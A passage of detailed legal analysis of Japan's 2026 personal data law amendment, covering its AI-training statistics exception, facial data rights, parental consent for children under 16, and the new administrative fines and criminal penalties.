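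If a company refuses a valid request, the person can sue, normally after waiting two weeks for an answer. When Diet members asked about a different consent exception in the amendment, the government pointed first to suspension requests, then to the Commission's advice and mediation service, and finally to the courts. Few people would sue over one record in a dataset of millions, and the amendment does not let consumer groups sue on their behalf.

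### Whether anyone can opt out

The minister answered this question directly in the 12 May debate. According to 渡邉, finding a notice does not entitle a person to tell the provider not to use their information. The amended Act contains no general right to opt out of the exception. Apart from the grounds above, an adult can object unconditionally only in special cases such as facial data.

The new exception looks more generous to companies when compared with the Act's separate opt-out procedure, under which a business must stop sharing a person's data if they object. Businesses have not been able to use that procedure for sensitive information since the category came into force in 2017. A right to object was therefore not enough protection for a business to share a medical history, and it needed consent or another exception. Now, if the recipient is making statistics, the business needs no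 consent and the patient has no right to object.

Ryo Koriyama's office warns in a briefing that the 2026 amendment could shift the Act towards data moving without the person's involvement (本人関与なきデータ流通), after a series of reforms that added protection, including the stronger suspension requests of 2020. That description fits the exception, but it fits the amendment as a whole less well, because the amendment also gives people more control over their facial data.

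One argument for having no opt-out is that people who object are unlikely to be a random sample. If patients with HIV or schizophrenia opted out more often than others, the training data would underrepresent the illnesses that carry the most stigma. An opt-out also costs money, since every clinic would have to record objections and remove those patients from each transfer. But Japan's medical data law has allowed patients to opt out since 2018, for much the same kind of research. The government would need to show that the missing records had damaged that research before the sampling argument could carry much weight.

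People still have some informal ways to refuse. A clinic can offer its patients an opt-out, and might do so to keep their trust. For web scraping, people may still be able to ask a developer not to collect data from a particular site, as the Commission envisaged in its 2023 warning to OpenAI. Such a request would stop future collection from that site, but would not by itself remove data the developer had already collected. The person would also need to know which site to name.

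### What a request can undo after training

A successful request is most useful before training starts, because the developer can then delete the record and the model never learns from it. After training, deletion keeps the record out of any later leak of the training data and out of the next version of the model, but it does not change the existing model.

Article 35 gives the developer little reason to go further. The developer has nothing to delete if the model contains no information about the person, and may be able to avoid retraining even if it does. For most requests, the Article lets a business take other measures to protect the person when stopping use of the data or deleting it would be very expensive or otherwise difficult. A developer that would have to spend millions of yen on retraining would probably offer to filter the person's name out of the model's answers instead, but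 this would not affect copies that customers had already downloaded.

渡邉 lists unlearning among the techniques for dealing with problems after training, but it is too unreliable to count as deletion. Publishing a table can't be undone either, although a properly made table should reveal nothing about the person.

People would therefore need time between the notice and the transfer. The Act requires companies to publish the notice before they transfer the data, but publishing it an hour before would seem to be enough. If the Commission reads its power over the method of publication broadly, it could ask for several weeks' warning. A delay would not create a right to refuse, but it would give someone with a good ground under Article 35 time to use that ground before the developer trained the model.

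### Stronger rights over facial data

The Diet made different choices about facial data. A camera can record people's faces without their noticing, and they can't change their face as they would a password. Before the amendment, the Act had no special rules for this data, and 渡邉 notes that businesses found it hard to tell how the general rules applied to the numerical template that software makes from a face.

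Article 21-2 deals with knowledge. Before a business handles facial feature data, it must tell people or make the following easy for them to find:

- its name, address and representative
- the fact that it handles such data, and for what purpose
- which bodily features the data describes
- how to ask for disclosure, deletion and so on

渡邉 thinks a sign reading "face recognition in use" would fall short of this. The government plans a Commission rule requiring clear signs in places such as the entrances of buildings with cameras. The House of Representatives committee asked for signs near the cameras and sensors themselves, and the House of Councillors committee also asked for signs where the people being scanned would notice them. Both committees wanted the signs to explain how to make a suspension request. This would answer the complaints about self-checkout machines.

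The duty applies only where the business uses the features to identify people, so systems that only measure crowds or the flow of people are outside the special rules. The distinction is sensible because a camera that only counts people poses less risk, but customers can't tell by looking which kind a shop has. A missing sign could mean that the shop isn't identifying anyone or that it is breaking the law.

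Under Articles 35(7) and (8), people can make a suspension request about their facial feature data without showing a violation or any likely harm, and the business must comply without delay unless an exception applies. Under Article 27(2), a business also can't share the data through the opt-out procedure, so it needs consent or another exception in the Act to share it.

Exceptions cover handling that other laws require and helping state bodies with their legal duties. Private camera operators can still give facial data to the police under the existing rules. Depending on how the exceptions apply to crime prevention, a shop might have to delete a suspected shoplifter's data on request, or might be allowed to keep an innocent customer on its list.

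A customer can require a shop to delete measurements of their face without giving a reason, but a patient can't require a clinic to keep a psychiatric diagnosis out of an AI project. This difference makes sense if the main danger is identification, since facial data is used to identify people. It makes less sense if privacy means control over who knows what, since strangers see a person's face every day.

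The October paper left out facial data, though Rijo noted that its overview table lists the provisions on which the Commission must make rules. The paper's list of topics for later meetings covers improper use, enforcement and guidelines, which suggests the Commission had assigned facial data to the first paper in the series. The signs at entrances are the clearest commitment the government made in the Diet. Their wording and the exceptions to suspension requests will determine how useful the new rights are.

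### Showing a face to have it deleted

A member of the Centrist Reform Alliance pointed out a paradox in the new right. People who object to a company holding their facial data must give it another image of their face, and perhaps a name it did not have. A shop with thousands of facial templates can't tell which one belongs to the person making the request without a new image to compare with its records.

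The government replied that the shop would use the image only briefly, to find and delete the data, and that the law forbids any other use. Members of the House of Councillors made the same objection and got a similar answer. Critics there said the procedure was too demanding for most people and would achieve little in practice.

The government's reply deals with misuse of the new image, but a person who distrusts the shop enough to want deletion still has a reason not to ask, because they must give it a better picture than the camera took. 渡邉 advises businesses to log when they take, store and delete the matching image, and to build systems that make other uses technically impossible. The Commission could ask for those logs after a complaint. A less intrusive method might work for some requests, such as letting customers give the time of their visit so that staff can find the recording.

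Coded medical records raise the same difficulty. If the clinics in the diabetes project send records labelled only with codes, the developer can't find a patient's record without help from the clinic or more details from the patient. The coding better protects patients' identities from the developer's staff, but it also makes patients' rights harder to use. Article 41(9) of the existing Act already makes this trade-off by exempting formally pseudonymised data from suspension requests.

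Deletion also lasts only until the customer's next visit, when the camera at the entrance will scan them again. The system can't recognise someone who has requested deletion unless it keeps their face template. A shop could avoid most of this problem by comparing each face with a short list of people it has reason to look for and deleting the data of everyone else within seconds, which would leave most customers with nothing to ask the shop to delete.

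## Parental consent for children under 16

Under the amended Act, a parent or guardian will exercise most of a child's rights over personal data until the child turns 16. Even so, the Act probably allows a company to train AI on a child's records without asking the parent first, because Article 40-2 determines who gives consent where consent is needed, and the statistics exception removes the need for it. A parent could reasonably conclude otherwise from early summaries of the bill. MLex's *Japan cabinet approves bill to amend personal data law for parliament submission* (2026) mentioned stronger protection for under-16s alongside easier use of sensitive data for AI training. Baker McKenzie wrote that using the data of under-16s would require their guardians' consent, subject to certain exceptions.

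### What is old and what is new

The Act had no special provision for children, but the Commission's guidance already expected companies to get a legal representative's consent for children up to an age between about 12 and 15. Companies had to judge whether a particular 14-year-old could consent alone. Uga told BUSINESS LAWYERS that children need stronger protection because their judgement is generally less developed, and he welcomed the new provisions as a step forward.

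| | Before the amendment | Under the amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Age below which a parent consents | Somewhere between about 12 and 15, in guidance | 16, in the Act |
| Ordinary sharing of a child's data | Parent's consent, under the guidance | Parent's consent (Article 40-2) |
| Stopping a lawful use | Only on a ground such as likely harm | No ground needed, with exceptions (Article 35(9) and (10)) |
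| Child's best interests | No express duty | Priority (Article 58-3) |
| Sharing a child's data for statistics or AI training | Parent's consent, under the guidance | Apparently nobody's consent |

If a person is under 16, Article 40-2 in principle replaces "the person" with "the person's legal representative" wherever the Act refers to consent from or notice to that person. A games company that wants to sell a 15-year-old's playing history to an advertiser will therefore need a parent's consent. 渡邉 says the same substitution applies to disclosure and suspension requests. Baker McKenzie notes an exception for businesses with justifiable grounds for not knowing that the person is under 16.

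Transitional provisions preserve earlier consents and notices that are equivalent to what the new law requires, so companies won't have to redo them for every existing account. A consent that a parent signed in 2025 should normally qualify. It is less clear when a consent that a child gave alone would qualify, and 渡邉 advises companies to decide case by case whether to ask again.

### Why the government chose 16

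The government told the Diet that it chose 16 because Japanese courts do not put witnesses under that age on oath, and because the GDPR sets the same age for children's consent to online services, though member states can lower it to 13. The government also said it wanted a clearer cutoff that still fitted the existing guidance.

The comparison with witnesses is loose because understanding a duty to tell the truth is different from foreseeing what a company might do with two years of location data. The GDPR is a closer model, and Japan has chosen the stricter end of the age range it allows. A fixed age is also much easier for a company to apply than a judgement about each child's maturity.

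Some older teenagers will lose independence as a result. Suppose a 15-year-old wants to use a counselling app without telling their parents. The app would record details of mental illness, which are sensitive information, so the company would normally need consent to collect them. Under Article 40-2, it would have to ask the parents for that consent, even though the teenager may want to talk about their parents. The House of Councillors committee seems to have recognised that children's situations differ. According to 渡邉, its supplementary resolution asks the government to take account of age and other circumstances, and refers to the Basic Act for Children, which defines a child as someone still developing in mind and body.

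### Whether a parent must agree to AI training

Suppose a tutoring company holds the test answers of 50,000 pupils and notes on which of them have a diagnosed learning disability. An AI developer wants the records to build a general model of how children learn fractions. If the project meets the conditions of the statistics exception, the company does not need consent from adult pupils, but Article 40-2 may create a separate duty to ask the parents of those under 16.

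The rule's structure suggests that it does not require a company to ask for consent, because substituting "legal representative" for "the person" changes who answers a request. Uga likewise describes the rule as applying to the consent a business needs to share data or use it for a new purpose. The Commission's January policy outline also presented it as a rule about who receives consent requests and notices, and proposed the statistics exception without excluding children.

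The amendment's separate exception for uses that are clearly not against the person's wishes also supports this reading. In their April commentary, 渡邉 and colleagues explain that for a child under 16, the business must judge those wishes from its dealings with the legal representative, such as the contract between them. So the exception still applies to children, with the parent in the child's place. The statistics exception doesn't require consent, so a parent has none to give, and the company publishes its notice instead of sending it to the person concerned.

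This is a reading of the text, not an official ruling. Neither the Commission's outline nor the Diet answers reported by 渡邉 expressly address children's data under the statistics exception. The Commission could still narrow the exception for children, because its rules will determine which statistical work is low-risk enough to qualify. Unless it does, the amendment will strengthen the parental consent requirement for most data sharing but remove it for AI training that meets the exception's conditions.

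School records raise the same issue, because municipalities run most of Japan's primary and junior high schools and the Commission planned to add both the statistics exception and the under-16 provisions to the rules for public bodies. A school may therefore need parental consent to share a child's record for one project, but not to share the same record for another project that falls under the statistics exception.

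The 2026 amendment similarly puts legal representatives in the child's place under the medical data law, which already gives patients notice and a chance to opt out. The parents of a child with leukaemia should therefore hear from the hospital before it passes the child's records to a certified operator. If the hospital uses the statistics exception instead, the parents have to find a public notice themselves.

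The European rule has a similar limit, since the GDPR's age threshold matters only when a company relies on consent. A company that relies on its legitimate interests does not need a parent's permission, but it must weigh those interests with particular care when the person is a child. Japan's exception requires no such weighing, so children's protection depends more on the parents' right to stop a use and on the duty to put the child's interests first.

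### Whether the right to stop fills the gap

Under Article 35(9) and (10), a parent can demand, without showing a violation or likely harm, that a business stop using or sharing a child's data. Adults do not have this power over most of their own data. If the tutoring company receives the demand before the transfer, the child's record should stay out of the project. For children under 16, the Act comes close to the opt-out that critics wanted for everyone.

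The exceptions may greatly limit this easier right. Baker McKenzie reports that it does not apply where the legal representative consented when the business collected the data, or where the processing is clearly unavoidable for a contract. 渡邉 also mentions an exception for requests that would seriously disrupt the proper running of the business.

The contract exception will probably do little to protect the tutoring company's AI project. The company has to process a child's answers to mark them, but it can teach fractions without sending those answers to a developer.

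The consent exception is more troubling. Parents usually tick a box when they sign a child up for lessons. If that consent covers everything the company later does with the data, they could lose the easier right as soon as they start using the service. A company might even ask for consent it doesn't need so that it can refuse later requests. A witness in the Diet objected that companies should not have such wide scope to refuse requests on the grounds that they originally obtained the data lawfully. The Commission could reduce the problem by limiting the exception to uses that the company explained when the parent agreed. A parent who agreed only to online maths lessons could then still object to AI training.

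The exception is less useful to the developer, which never asked the parents for anything. But parents face the same obstacles with the developer as adults do: notices they haven't seen, coded records and models that are already trained. The developer might also argue that removing records halfway through training would seriously disrupt its work. That argument would be weak against deleting one pupil's record from 50,000, but stronger if several thousand parents objected at once.

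The easier right also appears to end at 16, when the person can act alone. A 19-year-old who learns that a company has kept their childhood behaviour reports would have to rely on the grounds available to adults. Witness testimony included a call for people to have a right to erase such data once they grow up. That would help people whose parents never objected, though by then companies might already have used the data to train several models.

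For parents who are already watching, the right to stop is a real substitute for consent. Other parents may never hear of the project.

### What the child's best interests require

Article 58-3 requires businesses to give priority to the child's best interests when they handle the data of someone under 16, whether or not a parent notices anything. Uga describes the duty as one that legal representatives owe when they make disclosure and similar requests for a child. The January outline had proposed the duty for minors in general, including 16- and 17-year-olds, but 渡邉 describes the enacted duty as covering only under-16s.

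Baker McKenzie describes the businesses' duty as one of best efforts, taking into account the child's age and development. Breaching it is not in itself grounds for an administrative fine. 渡邉 expects the duty to influence how the Commission judges manipulative design, features that encourage addiction or overspending, and biased recommendations. A parent's consent would not automatically make these practices acceptable.

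The duty could also improve the statistics exception. The Commission could say in guidelines that a child's best interests normally justify removing unnecessary details even where that is technically difficult, or that developers should leave out children's records when adults' records would do. Without such guidance, the tutoring company can argue that a better maths model is good for children, which may be true even if disclosing a particular child's learning disability was not in that child's interests.

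The October paper did not cover children. Both committees asked the government to treat the child's best interests as the highest priority and to make sure that schools and nurseries know the new rules.

### When parent and child have different interests

According to 渡邉, those who raised concerns about profiling and about abusive parents included members of the Centrist Reform Alliance in the lower house and the Democratic Party for the People in the upper house. A violent father may still be his child's legal representative. The government answered that he can legally consent for the child unless a court has ended or suspended his parental authority.

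That answer is clear enough for a company to follow, but courts often act long after abuse begins. A parent's power to request disclosure may also be more dangerous than the power to consent. Suppose a mother flees with her daughter and enrols her at a tutoring company in another city. The father could ask the company for the girl's records and find the new address in them. The Act already allows a business to refuse disclosure that might harm the person or someone else, but its staff must first recognise the danger. 渡邉 advises banks to set procedures for such requests, including checks on court rulings, changes of custody after divorce and children living in institutions.

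Uga wants the Act to deal expressly with conflicts of interest. He points out that some local governments' privacy ordinances used to require the child's consent as well as the parent's in such cases, and he would like the Commission to draw on them in its rules. Requiring both consents would give a 14-year-old a veto over an abusive parent's decision. It would help a five-year-old much less, and a company would still have to find out that there was a conflict. The Commission could also set up a simple way for children, schools or child welfare offices to warn a company.

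The amendment helps people who need to share information about suspected abuse. The Act already allowed a business to share data without consent when this was especially necessary for a child's sound upbringing and consent was difficult to obtain. But an abusive parent may be easy to reach, so a cautious organisation could doubt whether the exception applied. 渡邉 and colleagues explain that the exception will also apply when there are reasonable grounds for not seeking consent.

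Conflicts can arise in loving families too. A mother might write a public blog about her son's autism, using his name. A developer that meets the conditions could collect the posts under the statistics exception without anyone's consent. Only a parent could use the easier right to make the developer stop using the data, and the parent most likely to know about the posts is the one who published them. Uga's proposal would not solve this, because it would add the child's consent only where the Act already requires the parent's.

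### Profiling of pupils

Diet members were worried about AI that links parents' incomes with children's tooth decay and school results. If a city found that children with untreated tooth decay tend to fall behind in reading, it could offer them extra help, but a private school could use the same pattern to reject them.

The statistics exception could cover finding the pattern, but not scoring each child. However, a school generally does not need consent under the Act to score its own pupils using records it already holds for that stated purpose, so their parents have no consent to withhold under Article 40-2. The consent rules therefore offer little protection against profiling within one organisation, even though a prediction is most likely to affect a child there.

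The government relied mainly on Article 19, which prohibits improper use of personal information. Officials said it would be illegal to create and publish an AI model while foreseeing that it could lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 19 could therefore stop a company from selling an admissions tool designed to reject poor children. It is harder to apply to software that gives those children easier exercises, because any discrimination may be unintentional and the effect may take years to appear. Such software might still conflict with the child's best interests, and parents could demand that the school stop using their child's data, subject to the exceptions.

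The House of Representatives committee asked the government to keep studying whether high-precision profiling needs its own rules. For now, Japanese law gives children and parents no specific right to refuse profiling.

### How a company is to know a user's age

The under-16 rules work only if a company knows which of its users are under 16. The Act does not prescribe a method of checking age. The government told the Diet that no single standard would suit every service, and that guidelines would set out what to consider and give examples. The minister wanted more careful checks where the data was sensitive or the consequences serious, but did not want to discourage companies from offering services to children.

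渡邉 thinks that entering a date of birth or ticking an age box may be enough for a low-risk service. In his view, a company cannot rely on a ticked box to treat a user as 16 or older if it knows, or could easily find out, that the user is younger. A homework app for 11-year-olds, for example, would struggle to justify relying on one. He expects stronger checks for sensitive information, high-risk profiling and financial services. Banks have an advantage because anti-money-laundering law already requires them to confirm a customer's date of birth when the customer opens an account.

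Stronger checks themselves intrude on privacy. An app that demanded an identity card from everyone to find its few child users would collect a lot of information it otherwise had no reason to hold. It could reduce this problem by checking the card and recording only whether the user is under 16. It might also have to confirm that the adult giving consent is the child's legal representative, which a date of birth cannot show.

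The exception for justifiable ignorance creates the opposite risk, that a company may avoid learning people's ages. The guidelines will need to make clear that a company cannot rely on the exception if it deliberately avoids finding out. The excuse is more convincing for a general web scraper, since a post about someone's illness often doesn't indicate their age.

Removing personal details from AI training data can make children harder to protect. If the tutoring company deletes birth dates before sharing its records, the developer may no longer be able to tell which records belong to children under 16. The company could replace each birth date with a marker showing only whether the pupil is under 16, and the developer could then apply stricter security to those children's records or leave them out. The marker would become outdated once a pupil turned 16, but this would usually mean that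 the developer gave a 17-year-old's record more protection than it needed.

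## Administrative fines and criminal penalties

Suppose the developer ignores the marker and uses the tutoring company's records to sell advertising aimed at the pupils' parents. The Commission could order the developer to pay an administrative fine (課徴金), which takes back what it earned and involves no criminal trial. Prosecutors could also charge the people responsible with a crime, and a court could then imprison them or impose a criminal fine (罰金). Administrative fines and criminal penalties have different conditions, maximum amounts and start dates, and a company can be liable for one without the other.

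### Which violations can lead to an administrative fine

Articles 148-3 to 148-17 set up the administrative fines, which cover four kinds of violation:

- **Improper use (part of Article 19):** giving personal information to someone likely to break the law or discriminate unfairly with it, or using it at such a person's request.
- **Wrongful acquisition (Article 20(1)):** obtaining personal information by deceit or other improper means, and using it.
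- **Unlawful third-party provision (Article 27(1)):** sharing personal data without consent or another legal ground.
- **Breach of the statistics exception (Articles 30-2 and 31-3):** for example, selling the records without turning them into statistics, or profiting from a use outside the published work.

A company that commits these violations can no longer keep the proceeds just because it stops when the Commission orders it to. PwC Legal Japan notes that the fines also apply to foreign companies covered by the APPI.

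The fine scheme does not cover many other duties. A shop that puts up no sign about its face-recognition cameras breaks Article 21-2, which is not on the list. The new ban on obtaining phone numbers or email addresses by deceit is not listed either, although 渡邉 notes that the Commission could still impose a fine if the information was in fact personal information and one of the listed articles applied.

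A developer that receives hospital records under the statistics exception and uses them to improve an unrelated product risks a fine, but a contractor that does the same with a client hospital's records breaches Article 30-3, which is not on the list. 渡邉 thinks that absorbing a client's data into the contractor's own databases and models could amount in substance to third-party provision, which might still allow the Commission to fine the contractor. If the Commission does not accept that reading, a developer would risk less by misusing data as a contractor than under the exception.

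### What the Commission has to show

A listed violation leads to a fine only if it also meets several tests. The conduct must affect more than 1,000 people. The company must also have received money or something else of value, either for the violation or for stopping it. Payment for stopping would include the fees a website charges bankrupt people to remove their names after publishing them.

The harm to people's rights must also be more than minor. This test could be hard to apply to misuse of data shared under the exception. A developer that uses diagnoses to show diabetics advertisements for food supplements can argue that an unwanted advertisement does little damage. The Commission could answer that the harm is using a medical record in a way that breaks the promise that made the transfer lawful. If it counted only the harm patients noticed, it could rarely fine hidden misuse.

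A company escapes the fine if it took reasonable care to prevent the violation. 渡邉 expects the Commission to look at how the company reviewed projects, drafted contracts, limited access, trained staff and carried out audits. The government told the Diet that the standard would vary with the size of the business and with the nature, amount and handling of the data. PwC Legal Japan thinks it is not yet clear what will be enough, and that a company without a proper compliance system will find it harder to show that it took care.

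The care test is fair to a company whose employee secretly copies a database to sell. It also gives large companies an advantage, since they can afford to document their precautions. The Commission's guidelines will need to distinguish precautions that would have stopped the misuse from paperwork that only prohibits it.

### How the gain determines the amount

The fine equals the money or other benefit that the company received for the violation, or for ending it, regardless of the company's total sales. A Cabinet Order will set the calculation method, and 渡邉 expects it to be difficult to work out which part of a company's income came from the violation.

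It is unclear whether a company can deduct its costs when the fine is calculated. If advertisers pay a developer ¥300 million for a campaign that costs ¥120 million to run, its profit is ¥180 million. The Act refers to money received, which suggests that the starting point is the full ¥300 million. A fine equal to the developer's receipts would leave it ¥120 million worse off than if it had never run the campaign, while a fine equal to its profit would return it to where it started.

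The developer might also argue that the advertisers would have paid ¥200 million for untargeted space anyway, so the violation brought in only ¥100 million. Accepting that argument would cut the fine by two-thirds and require the Commission to guess what the advertisers would have paid without the patients' data.

A benefit is even harder to value when nobody pays for it. For example, a developer might use hospital records to test its next product and save six months of work. This use is plainly outside the exception, but no customer has paid for it. Unless the Cabinet Order specifies how to value savings, the fine could be very small, or the Commission might be unable to impose one. Misuse inside an AI company may often take this form, because the data improves a product the company would have sold anyway.

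The fine is higher for a company that the Commission has fined before and lower for one that reports its own violation. The reduction is meant to reveal hidden misuse, but whether it works depends on how likely the Commission was to find out anyway.

### The two criminal offences

The criminal changes take effect on 17 January 2027, up to eighteen months before the administrative fines. Prosecutors must prove a wrongful purpose, but the 1,000-person threshold and the tests of care and gain described above do not apply.

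Article 178 covers people in business who supply or misappropriate a database of personal information they handle at work. Until now, this was an offence only if they sought an illicit profit for themselves or someone else. The amendment adds the purpose of harming the person in the data or anyone else. In their April commentary, 渡邉 and colleagues give revenge, harassment, threats and stalking as examples. An employee who posts a former manager's customer list online out of spite could therefore commit the offence even without seeking a profit. Article 179 makes the same change for public bodies.

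Article 180 creates an offence of wrongful acquisition. The offender must seek an illicit profit or intend harm, and must obtain personal information by one of these means:

- deceiving, attacking or threatening someone
- doing something that undermines the holder's control of the information

According to the commentary, undermining control could include bypassing a login procedure, exploiting a software flaw or exceeding one's own access rights. Prosecutors will thus be able to act when someone takes the data, even if that person has not shared or misused it.

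The new offence could matter to the statistics exception once the exception takes effect. A developer that tells a clinic it wants records to train a diagnostic model, while already planning to sell the patients' details, has arguably obtained the records by deception for an illicit profit. If the developer was honest at first and changed its plans a year later, the acquisition offence would not apply, and prosecutors would have to argue that it misappropriated the database. In both cases they would need evidence of what the developer's staff intended, such as emails or witnesses.

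How severe the new sentences are is surprisingly hard to establish from the legal guides. The commentary of April and 渡邉's July guide to the promulgated Act give different maximums:

| Offence | Old maximum | New maximum, July guide | New maximum, April commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying or misappropriating a database (Articles 178 and 179) | 1 year or ¥500,000 | 2 years or ¥1 million | 3 years or ¥5 million |
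| Wrongful acquisition (Article 180) | No separate offence | 2 years or ¥1 million | 1 year or ¥1 million |

The Diet passed the government's text unchanged, so a late amendment does not explain why the July guide and the April commentary give different figures. The guide is more recent and follows the promulgated Act, but the commentary goes through the bill article by article. Until someone checks the figures against the official gazette, the safe conclusion is that the maximum for the database offence at least doubles.

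These figures apply to individuals. The 2020 amendment had already raised the maximum criminal fine for a company convicted of the database offence to ¥100 million. In principle, if a company had earned only a few million yen, a criminal court could therefore fine it far more than the Commission could.

In his BUSINESS LAWYERS interview, Uga welcomed both changes to the criminal law but said that the police and prosecutors are busy with ordinary crime and seldom pursue breaches of administrative law. He said criminal penalties for such breaches hardly function, which is why reformers had put their hopes in administrative fines.

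The amendment also creates a small non-criminal penalty (過料), separate from the administrative fine. A recipient that lies when a business checks its identity or purpose under the opt-out procedure may have to pay up to ¥100,000, also from 17 January 2027. That is a small expense for a buyer planning to use the list for fraud. Such a buyer faces a greater risk from the acquisition offence, since lying to get the list is a form of deception.

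### Three hypothetical cases

The following cases show how the rules differ in effect. Their figures are invented, and the main body of the amendment is assumed to be in force.

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer with annual sales of ¥50 billion receives the records of 200,000 patients under the exception and uses their diagnoses to target them with advertisements. Supplement makers pay it ¥300 million for the campaign, which costs ¥120 million to run. If the Commission finds serious harm and a lack of care, the developer pays a fine of ¥300 million, or ¥180 million if the Cabinet Order allows it to deduct its costs.

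If a small company sold the names and addresses of 900 elderly people to a fraud gang for ¥10,000 each, it would earn ¥9 million and pay no administrative fine, because the number of people is below the threshold. The people who sold the list could still be prosecuted for supplying a database. If the list had 1,001 names at the same price, the company could also be fined ¥10.01 million.

A hypothetical online shop with annual sales of ¥30 billion saves ¥200 million over five years by neglecting its security. A hacker then steals the details of a million customers. The shop pays no administrative fine, because failing to protect data is not on the list of violations that can be fined. It has committed neither of the offences described above, although the hacker may have committed the new one.

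The GDPR instead caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of the company's worldwide sales in the previous year, whichever is higher. The cap is €20 million or 4% for the most serious violations, such as processing data without a legal basis, and €10 million or 2% for breaches of the duty to keep data secure. The table converts these sums at an assumed rate of ¥170 to the euro.

| Case | Benefit to the company | Administrative fine in Japan | GDPR ceiling for similar conduct |
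|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | ¥300 million received, ¥180 million profit | ¥300 million if costs don't count | ¥3.4 billion |
| List seller | ¥9 million received | None | ¥3.4 billion |
| Online shop | ¥200 million saved | None | ¥1.7 billion |

The gap widens as companies grow. If the developer's worldwide sales were ¥1 trillion, the European ceiling would be ¥40 billion, while the Japanese fine would still be ¥300 million. The European regulator also need not prove that the company earned anything, so it could fine a developer that used the data only to improve its own product.

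European regulators must keep fines proportionate, however, so a tiny list seller is unlikely to pay ¥3.4 billion. Uga acknowledged that regulators in the EU and China, which has a similar turnover-based ceiling, often impose fines far below the maximum, but he argued that a high ceiling forces companies to plan for the worst case. In Japan, the developer can use the price it charges its customers to calculate its maximum administrative fine before it starts.

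A list seller with 5,000 names could stay below the threshold for fines by selling them to different buyers in batches of 900. To prevent this, the rules or guidelines will need to specify when the Commission may add such sales together. In resolutions reprinted by 渡邉, both Diet committees asked the Commission to issue emergency orders and fines promptly if it finds serious violations by opt-out businesses, such as diverting data to the underground lists that criminals use. However, the Commission cannot impose fines where a list is too short to meet the threshold.

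### What leaving out security failures means

The shop's case is the most common of the three. According to 日本時事新聞's *個人情報保護委、安全管理の「手法の例示」に多要素認証など追加へ* (2026), the Commission received 2,094 reports of leaks or possible leaks through unauthorised access between 1 April and 16 October 2026. The reports covered about 260 million people, more than twice Japan's population, because the total counts a person once for each breach that affects them.

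The monthly number rose from 166 in April to 303 in September, and then reached 830 in the first sixteen days of October. Most of the incidents were fairly small, but 103 involved more than 100,000 people:

| People affected | Reports, 1 April to 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 | 1,681 |
| More than 100,000, up to 1 million | 62 |
| More than 1 million, up to 10 million | 35 |
| More than 10 million | 6 |

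The remaining reports did not yet give a number. Four of the six largest incidents came in the first half of October alone.

These are early figures. A company and its contractor may both have reported the same incident, which would inflate the total, but the count leaves out reports that banks, telecoms companies and some others send to their own ministries. A report also does not mean that the company broke the law, since a skilled attacker can get into a well-protected system.

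Even if the fines had already been in force, the exclusion would have prevented the Commission from imposing one for poor security alone in any of the 41 incidents affecting more than a million people, however careless the company had been. The causes it found in earlier cases included basic failures. Companies had not changed access rights when staff moved or left, and departments had been unclear about which of them was responsible for the data.

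The Commission has responded with advice. On 7 October it issued a public warning because of large-scale leaks, *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」* (個人情報保護委員会, 2026). Later that month it proposed adding examples of good practice to its security guidelines, such as multi-factor authentication (requiring proof of identity in addition to a password) and a general ban on sharing user IDs and passwords. According to 日本時事新聞, the Commission wants the changes to take effect before the original date of April 2027, but they add no new duties. A company that ignores the advice won't have to pay an administrative fine, though it may find it harder to argue that its security was adequate.

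The exclusion matters for the statistics exception because every transfer creates another copy that someone could steal. The Commission can take the proceeds if a developer sells a hospital's records, but the developer pays no fine if it leaves them on an unprotected server and a criminal sells them, even though the patients may suffer the same harm or worse.

The Commission could partly close this gap by keeping security in the definition of statistical work, because a transfer to a careless developer could then breach Article 27(1), which is on the list. But that article applies to the provider, so the hospital would be fined if it had received payment and had not checked the developer properly. The developer whose security failed might not be fined.

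### How the scheme narrowed between 2024 and 2026

The Commission had considered a broader scheme. An expert panel published its report on administrative fines and group lawsuits on 25 December 2024, according to the Commission secretariat's timeline, *個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しについて* (個人情報保護委員会事務局, 2026). しんぶん赤旗's *課徴金制度 後退させぬ* (2026) reports that the panel included breaches of the duty to keep data secure among the violations to be fined. The bill that the Cabinet approved in April 2026 left those breaches out.

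Business groups opposed the fines throughout the review. In a joint paper in April 2024, eight associations warned against adding restrictions, and the Japan Association of New Economy later opposed any administrative fine. The fines became law, but the enacted scheme covers far fewer companies than the panel's would have.

On 24 June 2026, Daimon, an opposition politician, told the House of Councillors committee that the government had cut the scheme back because business objected. Daimon had an obvious interest in saying so, but Uga, who supported much of the amendment, also accepted that business objections had helped to limit the scheme. Uga's agreement makes the explanation more credible, though it does not show which objection persuaded the government or whether the Commission had doubts of its own.

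The government publicly explained its "small start" by saying that Japan had never had such fines in this field. If the main body of the amendment takes effect on the last possible date, the promised review of the fines' level and scope will not be due until mid-2031.

渡邉 and colleagues explain that the scheme concentrates on violations that produce an identifiable illegal income, which the Commission can take away. A company that sells data has such an income, but one that loses data to a hacker usually does not. Critics reply that the hacked company has still saved money on security. Uga described a company that neglects security, uses the savings to undercut its competitors' prices and then leaks its customers' data. He thought that competitors who had paid for proper protection would find it hard to accept that the company keeps this advantage.

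Daimon made a similar argument to the Commission's secretary-general, 佐脇紀代志. According to しんぶん赤旗, Daimon said the fines exist to strip companies of gains from mishandling data and so to deter leaks, and the secretary-general did not dispute that purpose. Daimon then warned that some companies would stop spending on security if neglecting it carried no risk of a fine.

Companies do save money by underspending on security, but the Commission would have to estimate what a company should have spent over several years, and companies would contest the estimates. The GDPR avoids that problem by basing its ceiling on total sales. The two main criticisms of the Japanese scheme are therefore connected, because once the government had tied fines to an identifiable gain, it was difficult to include security failures. Adding them at the next review would probably require a second formula, such as a fixed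 sum for each person affected or a percentage of sales.

The best argument for leaving out a fine for poor security is that it would also penalize companies that are victims of a crime. But the Diet could have limited the fine to careless companies by applying the test of reasonable care, which already protects companies that did what they could.

The government said it would judge how the new law is working partly by counting published notices and the Commission's guidance, recommendations and orders. Those numbers will need careful interpretation, because if the Commission imposes no fines by 2031, that could mean either that companies are obeying the law or that the Commission has failed to find the ones that aren't.

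### When taking back the gain is enough to deter

A fine equal to the gain would deter a calculating company only if the company expected to be caught almost every time. Suppose a violation brings in receipts R and costs C to carry out, and the company faces a probability p of having to pay a fine F. Its average profit from breaking the law is:

R − C − p × F

If the fine F equals only the profit, R − C, the company still gains on average by breaking the law whenever the probability p of being fined is below 100%. If F equals the full revenue R, the violation is unprofitable on average once p exceeds the profit margin, (R − C) / R.

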